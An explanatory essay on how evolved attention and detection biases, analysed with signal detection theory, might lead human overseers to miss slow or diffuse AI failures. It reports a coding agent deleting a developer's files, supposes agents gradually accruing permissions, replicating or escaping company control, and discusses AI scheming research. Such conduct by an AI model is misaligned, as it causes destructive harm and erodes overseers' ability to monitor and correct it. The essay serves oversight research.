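# Evolved Detection Biases and the Dangerous AI Behaviors People Notice or Miss

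## What a detection bias is and what is claimed about AI oversight

A detection bias is a systematic difference in how readily people notice one kind of event compared with another of equal importance. The idea comes from psychology, and it bears on artificial intelligence because people now supervise AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment account. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and stopping harmful behavior by these agents. Overseers seldom watch an agent work. They read logs of what each agent did and rely on monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that check the activity and raise alerts.

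The coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar reported in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to how the agent handled a kind of link that makes one folder stand in for another. Nobody needs training to see that something went wrong. In a second, imaginary case, a company runs a hundred agents, and each gains one extra permission a month, such as access to another database or the right to send email outside the company. After a year the agents hold 1,200 extra permissions, and each agent's log has twelve lines about them among many thousands. Each permission was probably granted for a sensible reason, and nothing noticeable happened on any particular day, but the company may be in more danger than the developer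 ever was.

The claim about oversight, which generalizes from this contrast, is that people quickly notice sudden events and things that move and act like agents, but often miss changes that are slow, spread over many small actors, or growing by self-copying. Some psychologists attribute the quick detection to evolution, proposing that human attention is specialized for tracking people and animals, or that it errs toward seeing agents where there are none. If people have both tendencies, overseers are likely to underweight three kinds of AI failure. The first is replication, where an AI system makes further running copies of itself, or an instruction or trait spreads from one system to others. The second is diffuse coordination, where many agents act jointly but no single agent's record shows the whole. The third is the gradual accumulation of resources, permissions and influence.

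That is an extrapolation. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply many known biases to AI developers, policymakers and the public, but they deal largely with errors of judgment. For example, they argue that people may underrate unprecedented catastrophes because nobody can remember one. They also propose experiments to test whether the biases operate in AI settings as predicted. How well an overseer spots a harmful event in a log is a narrower question that requires more precise terms.

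### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer who misses harmful events may be unable to tell them from ordinary activity, or may see the difference but need a lot of evidence before speaking up. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s.

The theory applies wherever an observer must decide, case by case, whether a signal is present. For an overseer, the signal is harmful behavior and the noise is ordinary activity. Saying "yes" to a signal is a hit, and saying "no" to it is a miss. Saying "yes" to noise is a false alarm, and saying "no" to it is a correct rejection. The evidence in each case arouses some degree of suspicion. Harmful cases arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some harmless cases look bad and some harmful ones look fine. The observer says "yes" whenever suspicion passes a certain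 level, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms requires reducing the overlap, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

Two numbers describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations:

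d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion is c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2, where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A criterion of zero means no bias toward either answer, and a negative criterion means a bias toward "yes".

Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, review the same material. Ana catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Ben catches 95% and wrongly flags 49%.

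| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 95% | 49% | 1.64 | −0.03 | 1.67 | −0.81 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling harm from routine and differ only in how much evidence they require. Counting hits makes Ben look more vigilant, while averaging the share of harmful and harmless cases each gets right makes Ana look more accurate, at 80% to his 73%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through a similar pair of people in a memory test and warns that "percent correct" mixes up the ability to tell cases apart, called sensitivity, with the amount of evidence a person requires. He also explains that a test containing only signals cannot measure sensitivity, since a person who says "yes" to everything gets a perfect score. Anyone testing overseers could easily make this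 mistake by planting harmful actions in a log and counting how many an overseer finds without also counting the false alarms.

Getting the diagnosis wrong can lead to the wrong remedy. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in criterion, which has its own remedies. Those remedies would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining instead. d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers can check this with graded confidence ratings, but not with simple yes/no data.

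The distinction matters for the claim about oversight because the claim's two halves may concern different quantities. Being quick to see agents could largely reflect a low criterion, which also produces more false alarms. Missing slow change could reflect low sensitivity, in which case urging overseers to be more alert would do little good. An overseer with a d′ of only 0.5 for gradually expanding permissions would have to flag about 63% of harmless cases to catch 80% of harmful ones. At a d′ of zero, any increase in the hit rate raises the false-alarm rate by the same amount.

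### Why a biased criterion can be sensible

Whether Ana or Ben is the better overseer depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If each reviews 2,000 cases, of which 20 are harmful, Ana on average catches 16 and raises 396 false alarms, while Ben catches 19 and raises about 970. Ben catches three more harmful cases but raises about 574 more false alarms, so his criterion is better only if a miss is more than about 191 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is plainly not that bad when the harm is a deleted scratch file, but it might be when an agent copies itself out of the company's control.

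Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, turned this reasoning into a theory of how minds evolved. Engineers make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire does far more harm than a needless evacuation. Haselton and Buss argue that natural selection shaped human judgment in a similar way. Where one type of error was repeatedly more harmful over evolutionary history, selection favored decision rules that lean toward the less harmful error, even if people then made more errors in total.

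In its simplest form, the rule in *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) is that a completely protective response is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from the harm. Suppose fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms and still be normal. Strictly, that figure applies to noises right at the threshold. Louder and more lion-like noises would lower the share of false alarms, though most flights could still be needless.

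The theory fits the first half of the oversight claim well. Missing a predator could be fatal, so a low criterion for detecting agents makes sense. The second half is harder to explain this way. One would have to suppose that missing slow or scattered changes did our ancestors little harm, that looking for them took a lot of effort, or that people are bad at noticing them for reasons unrelated to the consequences of errors.

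Even where the theory fits, what it shows is disputed. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that a biased criterion does not require a biased belief. They calculate how strongly a person must believe in the danger before acting is worthwhile. For someone who always picks the better option, the minimum belief is 1/(1 + R), where R is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The minimum is 50% when the losses are equal, 25% when a miss is three times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad, as in Nesse's lion example, where a miss loses 9,900 more calories than fleeing would have and a needless flight uses 100. Most of the effect therefore comes from modest asymmetries, and the person never needs to be wrong about how likely lions are. Similarly, people cough a lot because a cough does little harm compared with disease, and McKay and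 Efferson see no reason to infer that the body has misread the evidence.

McKay and Efferson criticize *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), which counts a person as adopting a belief if the person behaves as though it were true. On that definition, they say, the theory largely restates ordinary decision theory. The more interesting conclusion, that selection favored distorted beliefs, requires the further assumption that something, such as the demands of the neural circuitry, kept accurate beliefs out of reach. Without that constraint, an accurate belief plus a cautious rule always does at least as well. This seems to me the right objection to measure the theory against, and it also applies to oversight. An overseer who dismisses most alerts may have an accurate idea of the risk, and may also know that a false alarm will take up an afternoon of their own time while a miss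 will mostly harm other people. Teaching that overseer about cognitive bias would change nothing, but changing who bears the consequences might.

Even a real distortion of belief need not do lasting damage if the evidence is clear, but it can grow when the evidence is unclear. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, model people who receive repeated signals about a danger that does not exist and, without knowing it, misread reassuring signals as alarming ones. If their misreading rate is ten percentage points higher than they realize and they regard each signal as 90% reliable, their belief in the danger tends to rise only while it is below one in eight. If they have the same misreading rate but regard signals as 60% reliable, their belief tends to rise until it reaches one half. The same arithmetic applies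 in reverse to an overseer biased toward seeing nothing wrong.

### Noticing, recognizing and acting

In signal detection, a "miss" is a single outcome, but in an organization several failures can produce it. In the example of the hundred agents, an overseer may never notice the new permissions because no one compares this month's list with last year's. Or the overseer may see every grant but fail to recognize its significance, because access to customer records and the right to send outside email each look routine and nobody considers the two together. Or the overseer may understand the danger but not act, perhaps because revoking the permissions would halt work that other departments depend on.

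Evidence about one of these stages is of little use for judging the others. Laboratory studies of attention mostly concern noticing. The biases that Roy-Stang and Davies discuss, such as giving too little weight to base rates, mostly concern recognition. McKay and Efferson's cost asymmetries concern action. An investigator can test the stages separately by asking overseers what changed, then telling them what changed and asking what it could lead to, then observing what they do once they have answered correctly. If they fail only at the last step, a better alert will not help them.

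### What "evolved" can mean

"Evolved" covers at least three ideas in this debate. A detection bias may be a specialized adaptation, which selection shaped because noticing that kind of thing helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. It may instead be a by-product of general limits on attention and memory. People who retain only a rough impression of last month will miss slow changes of every sort, whether or not such changes ever mattered to survival. Or it may be a learned habit, as when an engineer looks for sudden outages because all of their real emergencies have been sudden outages.

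These ideas lead to different predictions. If the bias is a specialized adaptation, it should follow ancestral categories more closely than modern dangers, so people should detect animals better than cars even where cars kill far more people. It should also appear early in life and across cultures. If the bias is a by-product, what people are looking at should hardly matter, and they should miss a slow change in a patch of color about as often as an equally slow change in an animal. If it is a learned habit, it should vary with occupation and upbringing and weaken with training and feedback.

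Real studies rarely give such clear results. Haselton and Buss used their theory to predict a bias that nobody had documented, that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. Among 217 undergraduates, women rated men as more commitment-averse (4.52 on a seven-point scale) than men rated other men (3.96). This successful prediction is some evidence for the theory, but other men's opinions are a doubtful measure of how willing men actually are to commit. Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate a woman's sexual interest when she was their sister. A second study supported this, though men could also learn that exception from their upbringing.

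Behavior is also weak evidence of a biased belief when acting on that belief has no downside. McKay and Efferson discuss a 2009 experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people kept expecting streaks in random sequences. Every way of guessing earned the same on average, so participants may have guessed as if streaks were real without believing in them. In a convincing test, people who act on the biased belief must do worse. McKay and Dennett surveyed possible cases of misbeliefs that natural selection favored in their own right. After excluding by-products and mere policies of action, they were left with only positive illusions.

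Efferson and colleagues show that people who copy one another can settle on a shared error even when each of them is rational, although in their model and experiment this happened only when neither the consequences of errors nor cognitive bias favored one choice. A team of overseers in which nobody escalates slow changes might have picked up that habit by imitation. *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* (Fox, 2024) proposes that what evolved is a general ability to set one's own biases from experience and culture. If Fox is right, a bias that yields to training could still have an evolutionary origin, and researchers would have to rely more on biases that persist even when people have strong reasons to drop them and plenty of practice at doing so.

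## How readily people detect agents and motion

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a box and asked what they saw. Nearly everyone described human dramas full of anger or jealousy. Willard and Russell-Wilks caution against treating this as a mistake in *Belief as explanation* (2025). Heider and Simmel had made the shapes move like agents to find out whether motion alone, without faces or body language, would lead people to infer motives. The viewers knew the shapes had no feelings, and they were describing the story they thought the experimenters wanted to tell. When later researchers altered or removed even one of the agent-like cues, people stopped seeing agents and struggled to make sense of the event.

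### Cues in motion

The most basic cue is movement that an object starts by itself. A dot that speeds up or turns with nothing touching it can look alive, even alone on a blank screen, while a ball set rolling by another ball looks inert. *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* cites findings that newborn babies are sensitive to self-started movement. Newly hatched chicks, which have had almost no chance to learn anything, prefer shapes that move by themselves to shapes that are pushed or move at a constant speed.

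Objects also look alive when they react to one another without touching. If a shape approaches a black square and the square moves off before contact, viewers tend to see the square as escaping. Viewers in the *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object* experiments also overestimated the square's speed, by more when the approaching shape crawled like a caterpillar.

Pursuit is the cue that psychologists have measured best. Much of the older work asked people to rate how alive or purposeful a shape looked, but *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* points out that such ratings mix what people see with what they reason out afterwards. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl avoided this problem by giving observers a task with right and wrong answers. Observers watched several identical discs move around a screen. In some displays one disc (the "wolf") pursued another (the "sheep"),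 and observers had to find the chase. This was easy when the wolf headed straight for the sheep. A wolf that took a looser path could still close in on the sheep, but observers often failed to see any chase, which Gao and his coauthors called stalking. The wolf's path need not be the shortest one for people to see a chase, however, according to the review *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*.

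The direction a shape points also seems to matter. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, the wolves were darts. Observers quickly spotted a chase when the wolf pointed at the sheep, and did much worse when it pointed elsewhere. Darts moving at random appeared to be interacting with a dot when they all pointed at it, which Gao and colleagues named the wolfpack effect. In an interactive version, people steered a green circle with a mouse and avoided areas where the darts pointed at the circle.

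*Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2014) offers a more mundane explanation. People judge the center of a dart's body to be further forward than it is, so a dart turned toward the circle also seems nearer to it. People would steer away from darts that seemed nearer even if they did not perceive them as a pack. By changing the point around which the darts rotated, Šimkovic and Träuble showed that they could account for the behavior without treating orientation as a separate cue. *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings* (Kawabe, 2025) shows that a cue can change how people judge an object without helping them notice what it does. Placing eyes on an object so that it seemed to face a certain way made people rate it as more alive, but did not help them detect chasing.

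People have to search for even a real chase by working through subsets of the possible pairs of objects. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object on the screen slowed the search for a chasing pair about twice as much as it slowed the search for two objects of the same color. The number of possible pairs grows from 10 with five objects to 190 with twenty. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (2024) models how people cope with this as a fast search across the whole display for movements that look goal-directed, followed by a slower process that selects a few candidates and works out their intentions.

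The ability also isn't obviously built for spotting danger. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, participants were better at identifying the object being chased than the one chasing it, even though the chaser is the one that would pose a threat.

### Animals against vehicles

In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) proposed that human attention evolved to keep checking on people and animals, whether or not they are moving and whatever else a person is doing. For hunter-gatherers, other people were friends, mates and enemies, and animals were food or danger. Both can change course in a fraction of a second, while a tree or a hill stays put. New and colleagues contrasted this "animate monitoring hypothesis" with the view that attention has no built-in preferences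 for any category, only learned ones.

New and colleagues tested this with a spot-the-difference task. Participants saw a photograph of a natural scene for a quarter of a second, a white screen for the same time, then a version of the photograph in which one object had vanished or now faced the other way, then another white screen. The cycle repeated until the participant said whether anything was changing. The white screens hide the flicker that would otherwise draw the eye to the change, so people often miss large changes for several seconds. People should be quickest to notice changes to the objects they keep checking. In a third of the trials nothing changed, which allowed the researchers to count false alarms.

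The first experiment had 30 undergraduates and the second, a replication, had 38. Both used 70 scenes, 14 for each of five categories: people, animals, plants, movable objects such as staplers and wheelbarrows, and fixed objects such as houses and windmills. Participants caught 89% of the changes to people and animals but only 66% of the changes to everything else. They also noticed changes to people and animals faster, taking about 3.0 seconds in the first experiment, compared with 4.8 seconds for the rest. Everyone shown a scene in which a small, low-contrast elephant changed noticed it, while only 72% noticed the change to a larger, bright red minivan against a similar background.

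This difference reflects sensitivity rather than guessing. In the first experiment, participants raised 19 false alarms in roughly 690 trials without a change, a rate of about 2.8%. If that rate applies to both groups of objects, d′, a measure of sensitivity, is about 3.2 for people and animals and 2.3 for the rest.

New and colleagues then tested whether people and animals had an advantage because they were more interesting or because they happened to have more eye-catching colors or outlines in these photographs. A separate group of 26 people rated how interesting each object was, and the ratings no longer predicted detection once New and colleagues took into account whether the object was a person or animal. Turning the photographs upside down, which keeps the colors and outlines but makes the objects harder to recognize, removed the speed advantage. Blurring the photographs also removed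 it, and participants then caught fewer changes to people and animals (45%) than to other things (57%). New and colleagues concluded that the advantage depends on recognizing what the object is.

The critical comparison was between animals and vehicles, which also move under their own power. The participants, Californian undergraduates, had learned since childhood, as pedestrians and then as drivers, that failing to watch vehicles can be fatal, whereas animals such as elephants mattered very little in their lives. If experience trains attention, they should have noticed changes to vehicles at least as readily as changes to animals. In a fifth experiment, 38 new participants saw 96 scenes with changes to vehicles, stationary objects, people or animals. They caught about 91% of the changes to people and animals but only 64% of the changes to vehicles, which they were also about a second slower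 to notice. Counting only cars and trucks made no difference. Participants did notice changes to vehicles faster than changes to lampposts and keys, so experience may have had a modest effect. Implied motion did not explain the advantage for people and animals, because participants noticed changes to them just as well when they were in still poses as when they were shown moving.

Participants also detected changes to people no faster than changes to animals, despite a lifetime of looking at people. This is the pattern a specialized adaptation should produce. The result seemed reliable for almost a decade, and several other teams replicated it.

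### Swapping the objects

However, most of those teams had reused New and colleagues' photographs, in which the animals and vehicles appeared in separate sets of scenes. A photographer taking a picture of an elephant usually makes sure it is easy to see, whereas a minivan may just happen to be in the shot. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, tried to remove this problem. They expected an even larger advantage for animals without the noise from different backgrounds.

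In their first experiment, they used software to place about ten animals and ten artifacts at random on a picture of a grassy plain. They matched each animal with an artifact of similar size, brightness, contrast and complexity. One group of participants saw animals change in 64 positions and artifacts in 64 others. A second group saw the same scenes with each changing object replaced by its match from the other category.

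People detected animals about a quarter of a second faster than artifacts in the first group, but detected artifacts faster in the second, by a slightly larger margin. The same positions had the advantage in both groups, whether they held animals or artifacts.

Hagen and Laeng reused the 96 photographs from New and colleagues' vehicle experiment. With the photographs unaltered, they replicated the original result, with people taking 2.7 seconds to find animals and 4.2 seconds to find artifacts. They then edited the photographs to put artifacts where the animals had been, such as a pram in place of a dog in a backstreet. People found these artifacts as fast as they had found the animals.

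| Where the change took place | Mean time with an animal there | Mean time with an artifact there |
|---|---|---|
| Grassy plain, first 64 positions | 3.18 s | 3.07 s |
| Grassy plain, other 64 positions | 3.35 s | 3.40 s |
| New and colleagues' animal photographs | 2.66 s | 2.72 s |

None of the differences within a row is statistically significant, so most of the animals' advantage seems to come from the scene around the object. Hagen and Laeng also inverted and blurred the 96 photographs, and this time the animals kept an advantage of more than a second. That undermines the argument that the advantage depends on recognizing the object. However, New and colleagues had already reported differences between categories when they inverted this larger set, and had corrected for them statistically.

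The second experiment has two limitations. Hagen and Laeng could not make the opposite swap, because an animal would look absurd in place of a silo or on a rooftop. Some of the inserted artifacts also looked out of place, and odd objects attract attention, which could have hidden a real advantage for animals. To check this, Hagen and Laeng looked separately at the artifacts that people rated as fitting the scene well. In that comparison, people detected animals about 0.2 seconds faster. The difference was not significant, but the margin of error allowed for an advantage of nearly 0.6 seconds, so the experiment rules out an effect of a second and a half but not a moderate effect of category.

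If people monitor animals, they should also track them better than artifacts. Hagen, Espeseth and Laeng (2018) tested this in *Chasing Animals With Split Attention*. In the first experiment, twelve drawings appeared and two of them, an animal and an artifact, flashed as targets. Black discs then covered all twelve drawings and moved around for five to seven seconds, after which participants clicked on the two discs that hid the targets. They were right 77.9% of the time for animals and 77.2% for artifacts. This may not be a fair test, because the discs did not move like animals. In other experiments, participants watched moving pictures of animals and artifacts for changes. They did better with animals when the picture flipped to face the other way, but not when it grew or shrank, although an animal that is getting bigger is presumably the greater threat.

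Across all the experiments, 658 participants correctly reported 40,620 animals and 40,457 artifacts. They mistakenly picked non-target animals 11,790 times and non-target artifacts 11,789 times. The pooled advantage for animals was 0.71 percentage points, which is statistically significant but equivalent to tracking only about an eighth of an object more. Without the experiments on flipped pictures, it fell to 0.2 points and was no longer significant. Those experiments gave the only result that favored the hypothesis, so excluding them needed a good reason. Hagen and colleagues had a fair one, since the advantage vanished when they used the same pictures with a different kind of change, but they decided this after seeing the data.

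Some preference for animals remains under better controls. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* used pictures that look like one thing one way up and another when rotated, so that the same image can be a dog or a boot. Participants looked at five of these pictures, waited three seconds, and then said which one had changed. Nobody had mentioned animals to them. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when an animal had turned into an object, or the reverse, than when the change stayed within a category. This design controls for visual features about as tightly as possible, and the effect is far smaller than the 23-point gap New and colleagues found, although the two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

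People also recognize animals very quickly. According to *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, they can begin moving their eyes toward an animal within 120 to 130 milliseconds. When asked to look at a vehicle, they often looked first at the animal by mistake. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* tested people with rapid streams of pictures, in which spotting one item usually makes people miss another that soon follows. Spotting an animal did not cause this lapse, and animals that followed another item were still subject to it, but people did report animals more accurately.

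The category people detect quickly may be narrower than "animal." In the first experiment of *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, people found mammals faster than inanimate objects, but they did not find other animals significantly faster. Birds and insects also move by themselves, so they should have had the same advantage if people were detecting the capacity for self-started movement. The paper suggests that people respond to features such as fur and four legs. New and colleagues had listed venom among the reasons for watching animals, but a bias toward furry animals would do little to protect people from venomous ones such as scorpions.

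People recognize animals quickly, but animals have only a small and inconsistent advantage in attention, which may apply mainly to mammals. The large advantage over vehicles, which was the best evidence for an evolved specialization, has not held up. The evidence for motion cues is stronger, and the findings from newborns and chicks reasonably support the view that sensitivity to self-started movement is innate.

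### Seeing agents that are not there

Many writers on religion have argued that people are prone to over-detection, which differs from quick detection in that people also sense agents that are not there. The psychologist Justin Barrett, building on work by the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, proposed that humans have a hyperactive agency detection device, a mental mechanism that leads them to sense an agent on very little evidence. For example, someone who hears a branch snap in a dark forest at once senses that somebody is there. The evolutionary argument for such a device is the one from error management. According to this account, people then attribute beliefs and desires to whatever they have sensed, which encourages belief in spirits and gods.

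In signal detection terms, the hypothesis is that people have a low criterion for detecting agents, and Barrett expected threat to lower it further. Some indirect evidence supported this. When people look for faces in pure visual noise, false detections can reach 30 to 40%. In one earlier study, threatening pictures made anxious people more likely to hear speech that was not there.

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested the prediction directly in six experiments with 233 participants. Some participants looked for a moving human figure among distracting dots, after seeing threatening pictures or while listening to horror music. Others judged whether geometric figures were moving intentionally, also to horror music. The rest listened for a human voice in noise after a virtual-reality visit to a dark basement. Because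 every task included trials with no agent, Maij and colleagues could calculate both sensitivity and criterion.

Threat did not increase false detections in any of the experiments. In the five experiments on detecting a human figure or voice, participants leaned toward saying that nobody was there, contrary to the hypothesis. The number of agents people reported was unrelated to their belief in the supernatural.

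How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the bias is supposed to be automatic or to vary with the likely consequences of an error. Participants in a laboratory know that no one will attack them, and missing a voice in the noise does them no harm. If people set their criterion by the likely consequences, they had no reason to lower it there, and they might still lower it in a real forest. Maij and colleagues describe their threats as weak to moderate for this reason, and they planned the samples around a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a small one. But Barrett's device is supposed to be automatic, so it should not depend on a person first weighing the danger.

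Willard and Russell-Wilks go further. They accept that people detect agents quickly and easily, and that even infants can do it, but they reject the claim that this detection is hyperactive, saying nobody has found evidence for it in almost thirty years. People do see faces in clouds and cars, but the brain corrects the impression within about a quarter of a second, and small children know that a doll with a face is not alive. Where researchers have found a link between agency detection and supernatural belief, Willard and Russell-Wilks think the belief comes first and makes people quicker to sense spirits. A conference poster by Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025), *Chasing the supernatural*, reports that seeing life in moving shapes is related to spiritual experiences, which fits poorly with Maij and colleagues' null result. This correlation is compatible with influence in either direction.

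The hypothesis still has defenders. In a 2024 review, Atkinson argued that critics had confused the claim that agency detection explains how religion began with the claim that it explains how people keep up beliefs they already have. According to Atkinson, researchers rejected the device because they had the second claim in mind, and the logic of error management can rescue both claims. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers knew the difference, and had turned to the second claim to save the theory after evidence for a bias failed to appear. They are right at least about the logic, because the harm from missing a predator could explain why a bias toward seeing agents would have been useful but cannot show that people have one. McKay and Efferson's point that cautious behavior need not reflect a biased belief also applies here.

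Some philosophers have dropped the idea of a special device. On their account, the brain interprets unclear input according to what it expects, so someone who expects an agent nearby will tend to perceive one. This version is easier to defend, but it abandons much of the original claim, since expectations vary with place and experience.

Instead of the device, Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people dislike leaving important things unexplained. When someone has no simpler account of a drought or a run of bad luck, they turn to the kind of explanation they know best, which is that somebody wanted it to happen. This takes time and effort, and it becomes less common as better explanations spread, as happened with the weather. On this account, people see what is in front of them fairly accurately, and they over-detect agents mainly because they attribute minds to things later, while trying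 to work out why those things behaved as they did.

### Reading intention into AI systems

An overseer who reads a list of an AI agent's commands gets none of the motion cues that made one disc seem to chase another in these experiments. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether overseers will notice a misbehaving agent. At most, they suggest that an animated display of agents' activity would draw more attention than a table. Given Kawabe's result, though, people might find such a display more lifelike without detecting any more in it.

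AI models supply a different cue, language. A chatbot answers at once, in the first person, and its answer depends on what the user has just typed, which is something like reaction at a distance in written form. For most of human history, only people could do this. Willard and Russell-Wilks do not discuss chatbots, but their account fits them well. The output matters to the user, the mechanism behind it is obscure, and the easiest explanation is what the model "wants". If their account applies, people should attribute intention less freely once they have a mechanical explanation. For example, the deletion of the 48,000 files looks much more like treachery before one learns that the agent had mishandled a link between two folders.

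Experts may be prone to this too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue this about research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers grew attached to their animals and to good stories about them. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a new word. But she may have been naming some water and a bird, and no one could tell which from a single occasion with no comparison.

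Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. Researchers, they say, attribute human traits too freely, rely on anecdotes, and have too little theory about what would count as scheming. A transcript in which a model writes that it will deceive its developers is alarming partly because a person who wrote the same thing would mean it. But a model trained on human writing can produce such sentences for many reasons. For example, it may be continuing a story that the prompt set up, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers told the story they thought someone wanted from them.

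One reply is that the right standard of evidence depends on the question. Some researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to test a developer's claim that it always follows its rules. A single clear violation refutes that claim, with no need for a control condition. The reply is correct that an anecdote is good evidence that something can happen, but an anecdote is poor evidence of how often it happens without prodding, or why. Calling the behavior scheming is a claim about why it happens, so it requires a comparison, such as running the same model on the same task with and without anything to gain from deceiving. If the model makes false statements equally often either way, strategy is a bad explanation for them.

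An overseer who has been warned against seeing intentions everywhere may demand more evidence before inferring one, and so miss more real cases. Comparing behavior between conditions can instead improve the overseer's ability to tell real cases from false ones. Often the overseer doesn't need to settle whether an action was intended. The developer's files were gone whether or not Claude Code had meant to delete them, and the first job was to stop it from deleting more.

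## Why gradual change goes unnoticed

The white screens in New and colleagues' spot-the-difference task hid the flicker that a sudden change causes. This flicker, which vision scientists call a transient, usually draws attention before the viewer has decided to look. A change that takes ten or twenty seconds causes no noticeable flicker, because the picture barely differs from one moment to the next. To find the change, the viewer has to remember how the picture looked earlier and compare that with how it looks now. Psychologists use the term "slow change blindness" for the failure to notice a large change that happens gradually in full view.

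### Changes that happen in full view

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people can miss a large change when nothing covers it, such as a blink or a blank screen. Researchers had previously assumed that they could not. The study used pairs of photographs that differed only in the presence or color of one object. When one photograph replaced the other instantly, nine viewers found nearly all the changes.

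In the main experiments, one group watched 12-second films in which the first photograph slowly dissolved into the second. Another group saw the first photograph for 11.25 seconds, then a gray screen for a quarter of a second, then the second photograph. Both groups knew that something would change and had to click on the change. A third group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the experimenters would alter.

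| Type of change | Instant swap | Gradual, over 12 seconds | Across a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changes color | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The groups in the main experiments had only 11 to 13 people each. The difference between 64% and 57% could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and the difference between 31% and 41% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Simons and colleagues suspect that some of the fading objects were easier to notice because they looked unnatural partway through. A half-faded chimney is transparent, unlike any real chimney, whereas a car turning from red to blue looks realistic at every stage.

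Lucky guesses probably inflated the scores. If people who missed a change clicked on the right place as often as the guessers did, the share of changes that participants really saw is (share found − share guessed) / (1 − share guessed). That comes to 57% for gradual object changes, about 14% for gradual color changes, and 26% for color changes across a blank screen. This correction is rough, since someone who has watched a whole film may guess differently from someone who has seen a single photograph.

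Participants had to click somewhere on every trial, so reluctance to report a change couldn't lower their scores. In signal detection terms, the misses reflect low sensitivity rather than a strict criterion. People could see the change happening if they attended to the right place, so eyesight doesn't explain the misses either. The altered area ranged from under 1% of the picture to about 12%, and its size was not reliably related to whether people found the change.

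Simons and colleagues suggest why people did poorly at spotting gradual color changes. People watching a film may expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they don't bother to memorize the colors at the start. People who know that a blank screen is coming realize that they will have to remember. Partway through a pilot study, one participant decided to rely on memory. She studied the picture at the start of each film, closed her eyes until the film ended, and then looked for what was different. Simons and colleagues don't report her score, so her case only illustrates the explanation, but the better performance across a blank screen is consistent with it.

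If people constantly monitor one another, as the animate monitoring hypothesis holds, they might notice when someone's expression changes. David, Laloyaux and colleagues tested this in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (2006), using photographs of everyday scenes with three actors in each. Over 12 seconds, either one actor's expression changed between neutral and emotional or an object changed color. Each group had 20 students. When the changes were sudden, students identified 81% to 85% of them. When the changes were gradual, only 15% noticed a change of expression, even though they had been told to look for a gradual change. Students who saw a brief blank screen between two still pictures detected about three times as many changes. David and colleagues excluded correct clicks that students called guesses, which may partly explain why their detection rates are lower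 than the raw figures from Simons and colleagues.

The students noticed changes in faces more often than changes in the color of objects. This could reflect the kind of attentional bias toward people that New and colleagues proposed. But the faces were also the most interesting part of each scene, and people look more at whatever interests them, which could explain the same result. When five other students described the photographs, they talked mainly about the faces and hardly mentioned most of the objects that changed color. The speed of the change mattered far more than what was changing, roughly as one would expect if slow change blindness is a by-product of general limits on attention and memory rather than a specialized adaptation.

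The largest of these studies is *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 923 people each watched one 20-second cartoon video in which a large object near the center changed color over 16 seconds. The video also contained one to three quick changes, each lasting a second. Participants reported 44% of the quick changes but only 12% of the slow ones. In three of the videos, a yellow object slowly turned orange and nobody noticed. People noticed nearly 80% of the same color changes when they happened quickly, so the colors were different enough to tell apart.

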